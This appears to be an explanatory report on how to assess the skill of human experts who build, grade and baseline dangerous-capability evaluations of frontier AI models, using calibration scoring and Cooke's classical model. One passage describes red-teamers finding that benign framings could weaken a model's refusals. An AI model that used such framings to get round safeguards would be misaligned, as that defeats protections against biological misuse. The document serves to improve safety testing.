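# Verifying the Competence of Expert Evaluators in Frontier AI Assessments

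## Why the skill of expert judges matters in AI testing

Before releasing a powerful new AI model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, rely on human experts at almost every step. Experts write the questions, check the answer key and mark the model's answers. They often take the test themselves to provide a human comparison, and some advise on what the results mean for safety. Developers and testing organisations usually choose these experts for credentials such as degrees, job titles and years of experience, and seldom measure how good they are at the task itself.

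The virology results in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrate what is at stake. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download. It correctly answered 52% of 107 text-only questions about laboratory virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a companion test of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61% against an expert reference of 31%.

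Beam's results show that it knows more practical virology than virologists do only if the experts were good at this kind of virology, and their score of 21.1% does not settle whether they were. Specialists might score that low on very hard questions, but so might competent biologists working outside their specialty, people in a hurry, or people whose right answers a faulty key marked wrong. The 31% figure needs even more care, because Reflection AI describes it as a level above the median score of biologists who each answered a subset of questions in their own area, not as any group's average. Readers need to know who the experts were and how testers recruited them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to describe both.

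The scoring rule can also turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in scores. Each virology question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose every question had seven statements and an expert judged each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. That expert would get 21% of the questions fully right (0.8 to the seventh power). Someone who judged 91% of single statements correctly would get 52%. The arithmetic is rough because real statements within a question are not independent, but it suggests that an 11-point difference in skill on single statements could produce the whole 31-point gap, and that a somewhat better group of experts could close much of it.

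### What experts do in an evaluation

"Expert" covers at least six jobs in AI testing, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

Question writers need detailed, current knowledge and the ability to write a question with one defensible answer. Answer-key reviewers need to find other people's mistakes and admit when a question lies outside what they know. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave these jobs to different people when they built *SciPredict*, a test of whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments. One set of experts wrote 405 tasks from recently published studies, two rounds of domain experts reviewed them, and a separate group took the test for comparison. Building it took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000. The experiments had already been run, so the writers could base each answer on a published result, which many test makers cannot do.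 Without such results, the accuracy of the key depends on the skill of the people who wrote and reviewed it.

Baseline participants sit the test, and their scores make up the expert baseline. They need more than subject knowledge, because they have to perform the task with the tools and time limit provided. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recruited biologists for three tasks that combine DNA design or assembly with programming. Participants needed a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python, and the researchers checked their résumés. With up to five hours per task, they averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. All the models tested beat the median participant. Some of the human errors were biological, such as ruling out usable stretches of DNA too early, and others were faults in program logic. The baseline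 therefore reflects skill in both biology and programming, and a good biologist who programs only occasionally could lower it.

Graders score answers against a key or a rubric. They need to apply the same standard to the fiftieth answer as to the first, and to spot answers that are fluent but wrong.

Red-teamers, who probe a model for harmful behaviour, need persistence, inventiveness in phrasing requests, and enough subject knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. In April 2026, three PhDs from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the virology test, spent about 22 hours in conversation with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. They found that benign framings could sometimes weaken the model's refusals, but they did not systematically try to break its safeguards, which is a separate skill that a career in virology does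 not teach.

The last job is to judge overall risk. SecureBio also did this and concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity consideration. Such a judgment is a forecast of what people would do with a model, and there is little reason to assume that laboratory skill carries over to it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge that leads to superior, reproducible performance, and they report that such performance transfers little from one domain to another.

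### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and discrimination

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of their answers that match the ground truth. Accuracy doesn't show whether the judge knows which of those answers to trust.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that if a perfectly calibrated person gives many events a probability of 0.8, four in five of them happen. Most people fall short of this. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions made with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time, whereas in one well-known study of weather forecasters, it rained 90% of the times they gave a 90% chance of rain.

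Consistency means that a case gets the same judgment on different days or from different judges. Discrimination is the ability to give different judgments to cases that really differ. A grader who passes every answer is perfectly consistent but has no discrimination.

Two hypothetical virologists, Ana and Ben, each review 100 answers. Ana judges 80 correctly and says she is 95% sure of every judgment. Ben judges 70 correctly. He is 90% sure of 50 judgments and gets 45 of them right, and he is 50% sure of the other 50 and gets 25 right. Ana knows more but is overconfident. Ben is perfectly calibrated, and his confidence also shows which of his judgments are more likely to be right.

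The Brier score, a standard measure, captures the difference. For each answer, subtract 1 from the stated probability if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, then square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. *How to measure metacognition* splits it into three parts: the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus "resolution", which is discrimination applied to one's own answers. Ana's score is 0.16 + 0.0225 − 0 = 0.1825. Ben's is 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17, slightly better than hers despite his ten extra mistakes.

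Suppose a flawless second reviewer has time to check 50 of the 100 answers in an answer key. Checking Ben's 50 doubtful answers would catch 25 of his 30 mistakes and leave 5 in the key. Ana gives no hint of where her mistakes are, so checking a random 50 of her answers would catch about 10 of her 20 mistakes and leave about 10.

Experts can have low overall accuracy and still know which of their predictions are likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, human experts predicted experimental results correctly only about 20% of the time. They also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results rated least predictable to about 80% on those rated most predictable. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Sehwag and colleagues call the human pattern strong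 calibration. Strictly, it is discrimination, because a predictability rating is not a probability, but it is just as useful for deciding which predictions to rely on.

Even well-qualified experts can disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI-generated answers in a test of mental-health safety. Their agreement was poor on every factor they scored and worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Disagreement was concentrated on the highest-stakes items. It was also systematic, because the experts held different views of what an AI should do in such a conversation. Averaging their scores would therefore produce a number that none of them would endorse.

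Judges can all agree and still be wrong. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, from the stars to human behaviour, but whose conclusions bear no relation to what happens.

### How a weak expert changes the conclusion

In a hypothetical test, a model scores 50% and leading specialists would score 60%. If the testers instead recruit generalists for the human baseline, and they score 30%, the testers would report that the model beats experts by 20 points, even though it trails the leading specialists by 10.

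*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether AI models can operate specialised protein-design software. One task was to generate new protein variants with a tool called ProteinMPNN. Seven researchers with hands-on experience of such tools averaged 0.94, and four with only a general background in computational biology averaged 0.72. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86, which was below the experienced group, above the less experienced group and equal to the average of all eleven people. The groups were too small for any of these comparisons to be reliable (the standard error on the 0.72 was 0.24). On another task, choosing the most promising variants, the less experienced group scored lower (0.62 against 0.74) but rated its own success higher (4.2 against 3.6 out of 5), so self-ratings would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

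A human baseline also stops helping to distinguish one model from the next once models outscore all the experts. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on SecureBio's four knowledge tests, except one person who had answered only two questions on one of the tests. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored all the experts on three of the four.

Grading errors can push a score either way. Let *p* be the true share of a model's answers that are good, *s* the share of good answers that a grader passes, and *f* the share of flawed answers that the grader passes. The measured score is then *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). Suppose a mediocre grader passes 70% of good answers and 20% of flawed ones. A weak model with 10% good answers scores 25%, and a strong model with 70% good answers scores 55%. The grader has overstated the weak model's capability, understated the strong model's, and halved the gap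 between them. A developer that holds back models scoring 60% or more would release the strong model, while one with a 20% threshold would hold back the weak model.

Reflection AI ran an experiment whose results depended heavily on a single grader. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from another open-weight model, Kimi K3. One subject-matter expert scored all the plans against a rubric with 14 indicators. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi plan, with a score of 56, supplied about 85% of its group's total. If the grader had given that plan a zero, the Kimi average would have dropped to about 1.0. The company drew only the modest conclusion that neither model materially helps novices, but that also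 depends on the grader having been right to give so many plans a zero.

Errors in judging overall risk directly affect release decisions. A company might release any model its risk judge is at least 95% sure is safe. If an overconfident judge gives each model in a group a 98% chance of being safe when only 90% of them are, the company releases them all, and one in ten is dangerous. If an underconfident judge gives each of 100 models a 90% chance when 99 are safe, the company holds back 99 safe models to stop one dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside reviewers need good evidence to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution.

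How much an error matters depends on how the developer reaches its decision. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its framework means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. It based that rating largely on how Beam compared with other open models, so the 21.1% expert baseline could be far off without changing the outcome. A faulty answer key would be more serious, because it could change how the models rank. If a developer instead adds safeguards once a model reaches expert level, the baseline would determine when they are added, so a baseline that is too low would trigger them early and one that is too high would trigger them late.

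### Five answers and three questions of fact

There are five main views on how to get competent experts. The most common practice is to choose people by credentials and experience. A second view is that testers should first give candidates questions from their field to which the testers already know the answers. Others would judge experts by how they perform on the evaluation task itself, including how well they agree with one another. A fourth approach is to qualify the organisation that runs the evaluation, much as an outside body accredits a laboratory. Some would rely less on expert judgment and use automatic checks and experiments where they can.

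Evaluators often combine these. How much weight each one deserves depends largely on three factual questions: whether credentials predict accuracy, whether scores on test questions carry over to new ones, and how often expert-made evaluations are found to be wrong when somebody checks them.

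## The case for choosing experts by credentials and experience

The case for choosing experts by their degrees, licences and work history rests on two claims. The first is that a virologist with a PhD, for example, is much more likely to be a good judge of AI answers than an applicant without one, even if some virologists with PhDs are poor judges. The second is that evaluators cannot get better information at a price they can afford.

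### A cheap filter

The most obvious advantage of choosing experts by credentials and experience is speed. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers usually write their safety reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. A recruiter who knows no biology can confirm a degree or a job history from existing records. A skill test takes longer because someone who knows the subject at least as well as the candidates has to write it, keep it secret and mark it. That person may well be one of the specialists the evaluator was hoping to hire.

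The time saved by not testing experts matters more on small jobs. Sehwag and colleagues spent about 18 hours of expert time on each task in *SciPredict*, so a two-hour entry test for each expert would probably have added little to the total. The same test would be a real burden on a project where three people red-team for a few days.

Credentials also help an evaluator who plans to test candidates, because they can raise the share of competent people among those tested. Suppose a test passes 90% of competent candidates and 10% of incompetent ones. If an evaluator gives it to the general public, of whom perhaps 2% could do the job, only about 16% of those who pass will be competent, because incompetent people are so much more numerous. If the evaluator gives the same test only to people with a relevant doctorate, and half of them are competent, 90% of those who pass will be competent.

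Those percentages are invented, and the benefit shrinks if people with doctorates are not much more likely to be competent than other plausible applicants. Requiring a doctorate can also keep unsuitable people out, but it doesn't help the evaluator choose among applicants who all have one.

### Enough knowledge to catch an error

Training in a subject helps people notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives several examples. Experts and non-experts used the model to plan hypothetical biological and chemical attacks so that the company could judge how much it helped them. The model made order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and some of its yield and dose figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught the errors more often, while those who did not carried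 them forward. The model also occasionally misrepresented the findings of published studies, which only someone familiar with the field is likely to notice.

A grader without that background would pass many flawed answers and so overstate what the model can do. This is the system card's best evidence for requiring graders to have a minimum level of subject knowledge.

Another exercise with the same model gave less clear results. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. The strongest generalist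 team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Frontier Design Group and Anthropic conclude that generalists with the model's help largely overcame their lack of expertise. But the graders may not have been good enough to see the difference between the generalists' work and the specialists'. Anthropic describes the graders only as independent domain experts, and the results don't show which explanation is right. The work differed in at least one way, since specialists spotted a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. With only five teams, the ranking could also easily be due to chance.

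Even if Anthropic is right, the exercise doesn't show that credentials are unnecessary. All five biologists had PhD-level training, so the exercise compared a narrow qualification with a broader one. It also measured how well people produced a plan with AI help, not how well they could judge whether an AI's plan would work.

A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had a somewhat different result. The highest-rated report came from a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, according to passages from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One team's result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that specialists still have an advantage.

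### Judgments that nobody can mark

The argument for credentials is strongest where no answer key exists. One example is CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Evaluators cannot check this by having a team build the weapon, so somebody has to look at the model's output and estimate how far a capable team would get with it.

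Anthropic asked its experts to make that estimate on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the model helped about as much as a junior specialist with one or two years of experience would. A 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means the model provided rare, crucial insights that few experts could. To use the scale, a rater has to know what specialists at each level can do. People mostly learn that by working with them, and it would be hard to test with a written exam.

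Automatic scoring cannot readily replace experts. One test Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. A program scores the designs. Anthropic warns that the program may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to drop the test.

Other evaluation work also depends on judgments that no experiment could settle. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts, written by PhD-level experts, that measure which biology questions models refuse to answer. The prompts fall into three tiers, from topics SecureBio thinks should be restricted to topics it thinks should be open to everyone. Assigning a topic to a tier requires knowledge of the biology and a view about how much risk is acceptable. A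 doctorate gives some assurance that an expert has the knowledge, but very little that their view of acceptable risk is sound.

Without an answer key, evaluators have no direct way to find out whether a well-qualified expert is a good judge. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3, meaning that its help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. The third gave it a 0, meaning that it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The experts' qualifications do not help a reader decide which rating to believe.

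Anthropic's experts may not have been judging the same thing, because they rated scenarios they had developed themselves with the model. The third chemist might have asked harder questions, been worse at getting useful answers, or applied a stricter standard. Anthropic could have told these explanations apart by having all three experts rate the same transcripts. The experts were also rating the feasibility of plans they had helped shape, and they found most of those plans largely feasible.

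Anthropic based its decision on more than these ratings. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because of weaknesses that appeared across several exercises, including a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and overconfident technical estimates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives similar reasons for the same conclusion, citing failings that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Both decisions therefore depend heavily on experts' ability to recognise what is missing from a model's work.

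### Few specialists and sensitive material

In some fields an evaluator has very few experts to choose from. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that most of Anthropic's risk determination depends on human-run exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. If only a handful of suitable people are willing to help, rejecting half of them after a test may leave too few to do the work. The evaluator would also need someone to write the test, and the best-qualified authors would come from the same handful.

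Secrecy makes it harder to test experts directly. An exam on how to develop a novel weapon would be dangerous if it came with an answer key, so checking an expert's career is safer. A person who has worked in chemical or biological defence may also have experience handling sensitive information, which matters to a developer as much as scientific skill does.

These are good reasons for accepting credentials when nothing else is available, but a weak expert does the most damage on a small panel. Suppose that 80% of people with the right credentials are sound judges and an evaluator picks from them at random. The chance that sound judges are in the majority is more than 99% on a panel of 15, but about 90% on a panel of three. The chance that all three are sound is about 51%.

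An evaluator that cannot test its experts or recruit more of them can at least publish each person's rating, as Anthropic did for its red-teamers. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on one or two people. If Anthropic had reported only a median for chemistry, readers would not have seen the score of 0.

### What developers disclose about their experts

Anthropic describes some groups of experts in more detail than others in its account of testing Mythos 5.1. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes about Mythos 5.2 include the number of participants and some of the graders' results.

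| Exercise and model | People | Stated qualifications | Skill or agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 | 3 | Experts in chemical defence | Individual ratings of the model; no measure of the experts' skill |
| Biological red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 | No total in the text | Experts in biological defence, virology and biosecurity | Individual ratings, with a median of 2 for uplift; no measure of the experts' skill |
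| Rice blast exercise, Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists paired with AI specialists | PhD level; plant disease specialists on two teams, general microbiologists on three | Graders' scores for the teams' plans |
| Graders of the rice blast exercise | No number given | Independent domain experts | None |
| Virology test baseline, Mythos 5.1 | No number given | "Expert baseliners" | Average score of 0.221 |
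| RNA design baseline, Mythos 5.1 | 57 | People from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology | Scores on the task itself |
| Phage and rare-earth exercises, Mythos 5.2 | 16 in each | At least one team of phage experts | Graders' scores and time estimates |

The entry on the rice blast exercise's graders is the weakest. Their scores support the claim that generalists can nearly match specialists, but readers don't learn how many graders there were or how often they agreed.

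Credentials matter on the virology test because Anthropic treats a model's score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221, and weak participants pull that average down. This no longer makes much difference for leading models. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so it would have exceeded the threshold even if the experts' average had been twice as high.

In the RNA task, people predict how well RNA sequences perform in an unnamed experiment and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given it to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic compares models with the 75th percentile of this group and with its best member, so people who had the right background but did badly affect the comparison less. This works only because Dyno scored everyone on the task. Even with those scores, a high percentile of a weak group would still be a low standard.

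For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. They also gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates are opinions, since no team did the work without the model. A trial with a second set of teams working without it would give more reliable figures.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross CB-2, but complains that the company has not explained what result would have changed its mind. He describes such decisions as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He thinks this method gets most decisions right, but doubts that it will reveal a sudden jump in capability before it matters. Better-qualified experts would not solve that problem on their own. The developer also needs to state how it will act on their ratings, for example by naming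 a score at which it adds safeguards.

Short descriptions of experts are common elsewhere. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores on four knowledge tests with those of "PhD-level experts". OpenAI writes in the introduction to its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model, that it worked with "industry experts" to design and evaluate the model on tests ranging from medicinal chemistry to laboratory protocols. Sometimes the credential belongs to an organisation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the external evaluators that tried the model before release.

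Readers can learn from labels like these that a developer consulted suitable people, but the labels do not support a claim such as "the model beats experts". "PhD-level" covers both a new graduate and a leading researcher, and a virologist counts as PhD-level even on a question about plant disease.

### Large groups of professionals

When evaluators need hundreds of experts, they can combine credentials with other checks. OpenAI did this for GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Contributors needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, and a training course with a quiz.

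Experience is a natural qualification for this kind of test, which is meant to show whether a professional would prefer the model's work to a colleague's. Many of the tasks, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales presentation, have no single correct answer. Graders from the same occupation compared pieces of work without being told which came from a model. Agreement between human graders was 71%, so people with years of practice in the same job still differed fairly often about which piece was better. Some of this disagreement probably reflects legitimate differences in taste, but the agreement figure does not distinguish taste from carelessness.

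HealthBench, published by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, tests how models handle conversations about health. The team had 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, write scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations. A model then graded each answer against these criteria, and its grades agreed with the physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

A medical licence, unlike a job title, shows that a regulator has examined the person's training. Recruiting from many countries also brings in people who know which drugs and services are available locally. But neither the licence nor the agreement figure shows that a particular criterion is medically right, since physicians who trained on the same outdated guideline would agree with one another.

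*SciPredict* shows how evaluators can ask for different credentials for different jobs. Sehwag and colleagues report that 54.5% of the experts who built the test had doctorates, 34.3% had master's degrees and 11.2% had bachelor's degrees. In the separate group who took the test for comparison, 74.4% had doctorates, and the researchers matched all participants to questions in their subfields. The higher share of doctorates in the comparison group makes sense, because its members had to predict each result, while the experts who wrote the questions could look it up.

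Matching experts to their subfields is probably worth more than the extra doctorates. The test covers 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, and a PhD in one is little evidence of competence in another. An evaluator can use publications or job histories to match people at almost no cost, without testing them.

The experiments may have been hard to predict, and the researchers did not give the same questions to a comparison group without advanced degrees, so the baseline group's low accuracy isn't evidence against choosing people by credentials. A comparison group would have let them measure how much the doctorates and the matching affected accuracy.

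### What the STREAM standard asks developers to report

Evaluators who rely on credentials can at least describe them properly. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Several of the 28 questions in its summary checklist concern the people involved.

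The authors ask developers who use human graders to describe who the graders were, how they graded and how far they agreed with one another. Developers who use a human baseline should describe the participants and their recruitment, report their scores, explain how the researchers got people to perform at their best, and describe any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. Developers who use no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

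Answering the grader questions for Anthropic's rice blast exercise would fill the gaps in the table above by telling readers who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If the graders had disagreed widely, the second explanation of the result would be more plausible, namely that they could not see the difference between the plans.

None of the checklist's 28 questions is about how accurately each grader scored answers of known quality. The closest measures are grader agreement and, for baseline participants, test scores. Another question covers how developers created the grading criteria and what quality control they applied. A developer could report a test of its graders there, but could also answer without having run one.

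For model graders, the paper instead recommends that developers say whether anyone compared the model with human graders or with other models. The value of a comparison with human graders depends on how good those graders are.

The standard explicitly covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer can meet the standard with poor experts, as long as it describes them honestly. An honest description still helps, because an outside specialist who reads that general microbiologists marked a question about viral genetics can discount the result.

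Secrecy need not prevent this. If publishing a detail could help someone misuse a model, the paper recommends that developers give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Developers could handle information about their experts the same way. An institute could review the careers of three chemical weapons specialists and confirm that they were suitable, without the developer naming them publicly.

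### False credentials

The argument so far assumes that the person doing the work holds the credentials, which is less certain when hiring is remote. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise online scams, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews, reference checks and a background check. The background check found no problem because the identity belonged to a real person. The company found out when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

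This was an ordinary engineering job rather than paid work on an AI evaluation, so the case is not evidence of how common impersonation is among expert graders. But it shows that a determined impostor can pass the kinds of checks OpenAI used for GDPval. KnowBe4 advised other employers to look for inconsistencies in candidates' career histories, question candidates on camera about their work, and be suspicious of anyone who wants equipment sent somewhere other than where they say they live.

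The risk of fraud is probably greatest in large online projects, where recruiters have never met the applicants and a stolen or borrowed account can earn money for months. A panel of three defence chemists who have known one another for years is much harder to infiltrate. For large projects, evaluators could confirm degrees directly with universities, compare live video with an identity document, and repeat the comparison during the work, since a genuine doctor could pass every check at the start and then hand the account to someone else.

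## The case for testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, thinks anyone who relies on experts should test them on questions with known answers, much as a laboratory checks a new scale with a known weight. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, argue that expert judgments qualify as scientific data only if someone can compare them with observations. They object that panels and high-level committees usually ask the public to trust their members' credentials and offer no record of accurate predictions.

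Experts are hard to test because people consult them about things nobody has measured. Cooke's solution is to ask each expert two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the study needs answered. Calibration questions, also called seed questions, come from the same field, but the tester knows the answers, or soon will, and the expert does not. Experts who do better on the calibration questions have more influence on the answers to the target questions. This makes sense only if people who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions, which testers cannot assume.

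Cooke and two colleagues proposed the method in 1988, and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for work on the social cost of carbon. Colson and Cooke count 33 uses between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts in those studies gave statistically accurate answers, which is the main reason Colson and Cooke think testing is necessary.

### How the classical model scores an expert

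In Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, experts answer each question with three numbers. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first number, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. For example, a tester might ask what percentage of trainees in an unpublished study managed to grow a harmless virus. If an expert answers 20, 35 and 60 and the true figure is 41%, it falls between the second and third numbers.

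The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is accurate, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The expected shares are therefore *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The tester counts the true values that fell in each interval to get the observed shares, *s*.

The next step is to measure how far *s* is from *p*:

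*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here Σ means the sum over the four intervals, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing. If the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, *I* is zero. The tester multiplies *I* by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution, a standard way to judge whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance would explain. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth.

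The expert's statistical-accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. Scores range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

Two hypothetical chemists, Carla and Dev, each answer ten calibration questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected count | Carla | Dev |
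|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| *I* | 0 | 0.105 | 0.751 |
| 2*NI* | 0 | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Statistical-accuracy score | 1 | 0.55 | 0.002 |

Carla's two middle intervals each add 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.053. Dev's outer intervals each add 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.538, and his middle ones each subtract 0.162. Six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that Dev was 90% sure about. An expert whose 90% ranges were accurate would almost never miss that many, so Dev's score is close to zero.

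Carla does not get full marks, even though all ten true values fell inside her ranges. An accurate expert should miss about one time in ten, so never missing suggests that her ranges may be too wide. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, for an expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

Hanea and Nane also show why small differences between scores mean little. In their example, two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that one gets the middle number exactly right on four. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. The method counts a true value that equals the middle number as falling in the interval below it, so the four exact answers make that expert's counts look lopsided. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good and not ranking experts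 on finer differences.

### From scores to weights

An expert can avoid looking overconfident by giving very wide ranges, but those ranges are of little use. The classical model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert's answers concentrate probability in a small part of the possible range.

The analyst first sets a range for each question that contains every expert's answers and the true value, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. For percentages, the range can be 0 to 100. The score for one question is Σ *f* ln(*f*/*r*), where *f* is the probability the expert put in each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and *r* is the share of the whole range that the interval takes up. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 on a percentage question scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. So does one who answers 15, 17 and 75, despite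 the wider spread, because 45% of the probability is between 15 and 17. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical-accuracy score multiplied by their information score. If Dev's ranges were half as wide as Carla's, his information score might be 1.1 and hers 0.55. Carla's product would be about 0.30 and Dev's about 0.002, so she would get more than 99% of the weight. Dev's narrower ranges barely raise his weight because he is so often wrong. Colson and Cooke report that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so accuracy nearly always determines the weights.

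Finally, the analyst sets a cutoff and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below it. Analysts commonly try each expert's score as the cutoff and keep the cutoff that produces the best-performing combination. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions for each target question.

Weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions can exclude most of them, as it did in a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes of North America. Nine experts from universities, consultancies and government answered 13 such questions, on matters such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. Nobody could look up the answers because US agencies had not yet published the figures. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of the nine received any weight. The weighting made little difference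 to the central estimates of the damage, but the ranges would have been 34% wider on average if all nine had counted equally.

Hanea and Nane defend ignoring seven experts out of nine. They argue that an expert with no weight has usually contributed nothing that the others did not also know, and that everyone's answers still help to set the range. This is less reassuring for the tiny panels common in weapons-related testing. If two of three chemists fall below the cutoff, the result is one person's opinion, even if that person did well on the test.

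### How many questions a test needs

Cooke (2022) acknowledges in a technical note, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise, because differences on expert panels are usually large and experts have limited time.

A short test can miss overconfidence. Suppose a tester uses a simpler rule and rejects any expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on three or more of ten questions. Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would have a 7% chance of being rejected. But an expert whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time, the typical level of overconfidence reported by Larrick and Feiler, would have a 38% chance of passing.

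With 30 questions and a limit of five misses, the accurate expert would have a 7% chance of failing and the overconfident one an 8% chance of passing. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. An evaluator who has only an hour with each expert can run a shorter test, but should use it only to identify people like Dev.

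### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Many questions in AI testing have only two possible outcomes, such as whether a model will complete a task. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, suits these better than the classical model does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an expert who scores higher would have done better to say 50% every time.

The score also gives experts a reason to be honest. An expert who thinks the chance is 70% gets an expected score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse one of 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

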